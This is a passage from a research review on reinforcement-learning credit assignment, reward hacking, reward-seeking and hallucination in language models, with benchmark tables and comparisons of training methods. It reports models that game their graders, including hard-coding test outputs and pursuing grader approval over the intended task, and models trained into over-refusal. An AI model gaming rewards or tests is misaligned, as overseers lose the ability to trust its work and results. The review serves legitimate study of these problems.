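MONA also prevents the agent from discovering good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. If a search raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.6 but the overseer considers it a waste of time, the agent learns not to search, no matter how many attempts show that searching helps. The overseer's approval is only a proxy, so a model can learn to write steps that merely look sensible. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single turn, such as code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens in one turn, and all of them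 still share credit for that turn's reward.

MONA prevents reward hacking by deliberately introducing a large bias into credit assignment. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that credit assignment errors cause reward hacking.

### How training selects traits

A behaviour can also spread when it gets no credit. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that the success rates of different reasoning patterns stay fairly stable during reinforcement learning. Training mostly changes how often the model uses each pattern, by altering a few critical tokens.

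Suppose a model picks a good method half of the time, then writes in an overconfident tone in 80% of the solutions that use this method and 20% of the others. The tone has no effect on the reward, so its exact advantage is zero. But as the model learns to always use the good method, the share of overconfident solutions rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who saw only this increase might attribute it to errors in credit assignment, even though every advantage was exact.

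Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such effects. It quantifies each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common. These measurements could help replace arguments about why a trait spread.

Reward-seeking, in which a model pursues the grader's approval instead of the intended task, is a particular concern. Exact credit assignment can't prevent it if both aims earn the same reward in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of every level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

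*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Meinke, 2026), from the same project, separated the two aims in language models by training them on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that these beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, often acted on what they believed the grader rewarded in coding and alignment tasks. In an open model deliberately trained to hack rewards, the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preferences was 86%, compared with 33% in the original model.

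The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not replicate the effect.

*Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its mathematical toy model, this happens even when reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start. A plausible reason is that thinking about the grader can earn reward in many kinds of task, while a task-specific trick works in only one.

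The o3 and Olmo experiments compare checkpoints from different stages of training, so they can show whether a preference for the grader grew. Testing whether estimation errors contributed would require comparing training runs that use the same reward but different credit estimators.

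## Whether poor credit assignment causes hallucination

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't account for false statements the model made on the way. Several research teams conclude that such training teaches models to hallucinate. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that when false reasoning happens to end in the right answer, the reward reinforces the false reasoning too. This is true of any single response, but whether false statements become more common depends on the combined effect of the rewards across all responses.

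### A false sentence that changes nothing

Suppose a model solves a geometry problem 60% of the time, and in half of its attempts it remarks that Pythagoras lived in Rome. The remark is false but has no effect on the answer. With a baseline of 0.6, uniform credit gives the remark +0.4 in a correct response and −0.6 in a wrong one. Its average credit is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

Correct responses get +0.4 whether or not they include the false remark, so training on them reinforces leaving it out as strongly as including it.

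Noise can still change how often the remark appears. We can model the remark as a single choice with its own log-odds and a step size of 0.01 per response. After 10,000 responses, noise will typically have moved its frequency from 50% to about 44% or 56%, with either direction equally likely. If the remark instead raised the probability of success by 0.1, the same training would bring its frequency to about 87%. If it lowered the probability of success, it would become rarer.

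A steady rise in such remarks therefore needs one of three causes, two of which also appeared among the routes to reward hacking:

- The reward favours them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) separates random grading errors, whose effect depends on how frequent they are overall, from systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger.
- The credit estimate is biased. Suppose wrong responses run twice as long when they contain the remark, while correct ones don't. GRPO's division by length then halves the penalties per token but not the rewards, so the remark's average credit becomes positive.
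- They share parameters with useful behaviour. An update that makes the model state remembered facts more confidently may also make it state invented ones more confidently.

Exact credit assignment wouldn't remove the remark either. The remark's true advantage is zero, so training with exact advantages wouldn't discourage it.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with six non-reasoning counterparts on three tests. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA measure whether a model answers questions truthfully. In HaluEval, the model must choose which of two candidate answers is correct. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests.

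The next table shows two of these pairs, plus two OpenAI models that Li and Ng tested separately. Higher scores are better.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.2 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 6.9 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
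| o1 (reasoning) | 62.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |

Four of the six reasoning models, including the one with the lowest scores in the table, were distilled. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models to imitate R1's written reasoning, so no reward was ever used to assign credit to their tokens. The other two, R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 had too, and it did better than GPT-4o on all three tests.

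Missing knowledge also can't fully explain some of the lowest scores. Random guessing on HaluEval would score about 50%, so a score of 11.6% suggests that the model was systematically biased towards the wrong option or that the scoring program couldn't parse its answers.

Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. The most common cause was an error in the intermediate reasoning. The second most common was a final answer that didn't match correct reasoning, and the third was "overthinking", where R1 reached the right answer but kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one. The analysis doesn't establish whether training had reinforced these errors. It also can't measure how often reasoning corrected an error, because the sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse.

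Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the direction of the effect depends on the training pipeline. They tested factual recall on TriviaQA and on the harder SimpleQA. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each reasoning model's ordinary counterpart:

| Training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
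| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.3 | −16.0 |

R1 and DAPO-Qwen-32B were both trained with GRPO-style uniform credit, but R1 improved and DAPO-Qwen-32B got worse. Uniform credit therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the two pipelines differ in many other ways. Models trained only by imitation, which uses no reward, also got worse on average.

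R1 scored below DeepSeek-V3 in Li and Ng's tests and above it in these, but the tests measure different things. Accuracy on SimpleQA counts correct answers, so it can rise even as a model gives more false ones, if the model also declines to answer less often. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still open for models that have gone through both stages of training.

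### The three theorems

Li and Ng support their claim with three theorems about training on a reward of 1 or 0.

Their first theorem gives the variance of the update for a prompt with a single correct answer as p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient, where p is the probability of success. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.01, which doesn't fit their conclusion that the variance is extremely high when p is small. The noise relative to the mean does grow without limit as p approaches zero, as in the earlier calculation for REINFORCE, but noise doesn't push the model towards false statements over true ones.

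The next theorem states that training must keep the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its outputs are, above some minimum, and that this randomness produces hallucinations. The proof starts by requiring the policy to give every unexplored answer at least a small probability ε. Such a policy has high entropy by definition, so the proof assumes the exploration it is meant to derive. Nothing in the reward enforces this minimum probability, and in practice basic reinforcement learning often makes entropy collapse, according to the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues. Random outputs also needn't be false, since a model can vary its wording without changing the facts.

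The last theorem is sound. If a policy always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero, so the gradient is zero and training can't change the policy. Training also barely changes a real model that is right once in a million attempts. The theorem therefore explains why training fails to correct a confident error. But a zero gradient can't have pushed the model towards that error, so the error must come from pre-training or from earlier updates.

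### Training against false steps

Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), has an automatic verifier compare each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO uses the scores in two ways:

1. It adds the average sentence score to the reward for the final answer, then computes a GRPO advantage for the response.
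2. It flips the sign of this advantage for any sentence where the sign disagrees with the verifier. A contradicted sentence in a good response gets a penalty, and a supported sentence in a bad response gets a reward.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder rule. Unsupported steps get only a fraction α of a positive advantage, and supported steps get only the same fraction of a negative one.

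To compare the rules, suppose half of a group's responses are correct, so that GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, and that a verifier recognises the remark about Pythagoras as false. Leaving out the sentence scores that FSPO adds to the reward, the remark gets these credits:

| Method | In a correct response | In a wrong response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO | +1 | −1 | 0 |
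| FSPO | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gui and colleagues, with α = 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both methods discourage the remark by adding a penalty for falsehood that the original reward didn't contain. Their success is therefore good evidence that such a penalty works, but weak evidence that mistaken credit caused the falsehoods.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 8,500 maths problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. The model's score rose from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA, from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval, from 39.5 to 52.0 on HalluQA and from 65.2 to 89.5 on school-level maths. They also trained it on the same data with ordinary GRPO and with a version that added the average sentence score to the reward but kept uniform credit. FSPO beat both versions on HaluEval and competition maths, so judging each sentence separately helped more than just adding the average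 sentence score to the reward.

One weakness of the flipping rule is that it rewards any supported sentence in a bad response, even one unrelated to the question. Gui and colleagues object similarly to methods that check facts one by one, because a chain of true but irrelevant statements proves nothing. Their verifier checks whether a step uses the evidence needed for the answer. Compared with earlier methods for verifiable rewards, their method lowered hallucination rates by an average of 4.7 points and raised correctness by 1.6. It also changed the reward for refusing to answer, so these results don't isolate the effect of step-level credit.

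Nie and colleagues compared several methods on questions about a supplied text, where a hallucination is a statement that the text contradicts or doesn't support. These are the averages over five datasets for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy here measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Method | Answers the text supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2 | 44.9 |
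| GRPO | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5 | 54.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8 | 62.3 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the share of supported answers by 11 percentage points, more than FSPO did. But Nie and colleagues also report that training on the outcome alone made hallucinations in the reasoning worse, which is the most direct evidence that poor credit assignment causes hallucination. The cause is less certain, because their main measure counts a response's reasoning as faithful only if every sentence is. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being faithful, 36% of responses with 20 sentences pass, but only 13% of those with 40. Longer reasoning would therefore look less faithful even if individual sentences were no worse.

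They also tested whether false reasoning behind a correct answer does any harm. GPT-5.2 turned false sentences from such responses into new questions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. This figure is high partly because the researchers generated five candidate questions for each case and kept the one that produced the most errors. A fairer baseline would be the error rate on questions built from true sentences and selected in the same way. Still, the result is a good reason to care about false sentences even when the final answer is correct, because the same error may lead to wrong answers to other questions.

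Part of the method measures the effect of a false step directly. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the system removes that sentence and everything after it, then samples a new continuation. If the original response receives reward R and the new one receives R′, the original ending gets a credit of (R − R′)/2 and the new ending gets (R′ − R)/2. If the reward depended only on the answer, this comparison would on average give no penalty to a falsehood that doesn't affect the answer. The method penalises such falsehoods through separate sentence scores.

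Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, also attribute hallucination to outcome-only rewards. They score each reasoning step by how much the model's predictions change across its later layers, and treat a large change as a sign of deep reasoning. In hallucinated responses, the scores fluctuated more in the early steps, and later steps attended more to earlier steps with abnormal scores. But they found these patterns in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitation, so its own training is not evidence of what outcome rewards do.

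Their training method, GRPO-R, adds the score through potential-based shaping, which in its exact form doesn't change which policy is best, so GRPO-R comes closer than FSPO to changing only how credit is assigned. Sun and colleagues report better reasoning and fewer hallucinations than with GRPO. But the score measures a step's apparent depth, not how much the step contributed to success. A cleaner test would keep the outcome reward, replace uniform credit with measured advantages, as VinePPO does, and count the false sentences.

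### A reward for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an alternative explanation that does not involve errors in credit assignment. It argues that models hallucinate because the usual scoring rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

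Verifiable rewards usually follow the same rule. Suppose that, when asked for a certain date, a model abstains half the time and guesses otherwise, with a 10% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.05. The true advantage of guessing is 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05, and that of abstaining is −0.05. Exact credit assignment would therefore train the model to guess every time, and would do so faster than noisy credit assignment.

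Kalai and colleagues also explain why models give false answers even before reinforcement learning. A model easily learns the general form of a birthday in pre-training, but it can't infer a particular person's birthday from a pattern. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce such errors, but a reward that scores abstention as failure doesn't train the model to replace a wrong guess with an admission of ignorance.

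Accuracy scores can hide how often a model answers wrongly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains more and makes far fewer errors.

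They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions but also cut correct ones from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but if each wrong answer subtracts one point, the average score rises from 0.43 to 0.52.

Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors and a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is

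p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 3, for instance, makes it worth answering only with more than 75% confidence.

This work concerns how developers score and select models, so it doesn't by itself show what happens during reinforcement learning. Experiments on refusals do.

### Lost refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, instructing them to reply "I don't know" if necessary. All four models refused less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 30% to 8%.

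In one example puzzle, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. In the original version, the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed this fact, so the answer can't be determined. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. On answerable problems, such an assumption sometimes leads to the right answer, while giving up is never rewarded.

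The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them. The refusal rate on new unanswerable maths problems rose from 1% to 73% for one 7-billion-parameter model, from 2% to 90% for its instruction-tuned version and from 0% to 75% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The refusal rate of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

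Both versions of the experiment used PPO to assign credit. Changing the reward was enough to restore most refusals, which is hard to explain if credit errors had removed them. Accuracy mostly fell by 5 points or less, and by up to 10 on one small test.

Refusals also spread to factual questions that no one can answer, such as where all aliens live. One model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 9% to 99%. However, all five tests of answerable questions were in maths, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

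Such spillover can also make hallucination worse, which is consistent with the shared-parameter explanation. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which models should decline because no suitable tool is available. Reinforcement learning on school-level maths, which involved no tools, made the models more likely to invent or misuse them. But hallucinations also increased when the researchers prompted a model to reason without training it further, so training can't account for the whole effect.

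### Changing the reward and keeping the algorithm

*TruthRL* (2025) isolates the effect of the reward more directly by training with GRPO under two scoring schemes. The binary scheme gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score. The ternary scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions soon fell to almost zero with the binary reward but stayed at a meaningful level with the ternary one.

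A group with one abstention and one false answer shows why. Under the binary reward, both score 0, so there is no update. With the ternary reward, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the false answer an advantage of −1. In both cases, every token in a response gets the same credit.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses another scheme, which gives a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model that always abstained would earn the full reward, so the method depends on keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The model mostly learned to abstain on questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on difficult science questions.

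*KARL* (2026) finds that penalizing errors with the fixed ternary reward can also make a model abstain on almost everything early in training. With a score of −1 for errors, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than half of the time, and a model that is still learning often isn't. Once every response in a group is an abstention, learning stops, as on the plateau in Li and Ng's last theorem, but here the model keeps abstaining.

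Search agents can refuse to answer too rarely or too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), an agent trained only on answerable questions refused 0.5% of the time. Adding unanswerable questions raised this rate to as much as 52% when training started from scratch. Agents that had first learned from example searches remained overconfident.

A fixed penalty also can't suit every user, since a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a trivia game. Training a model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed to teach models different behaviour for different targets. The paper's own method, RLEC, trains the model to decide whether to answer or abstain according to the stated target.
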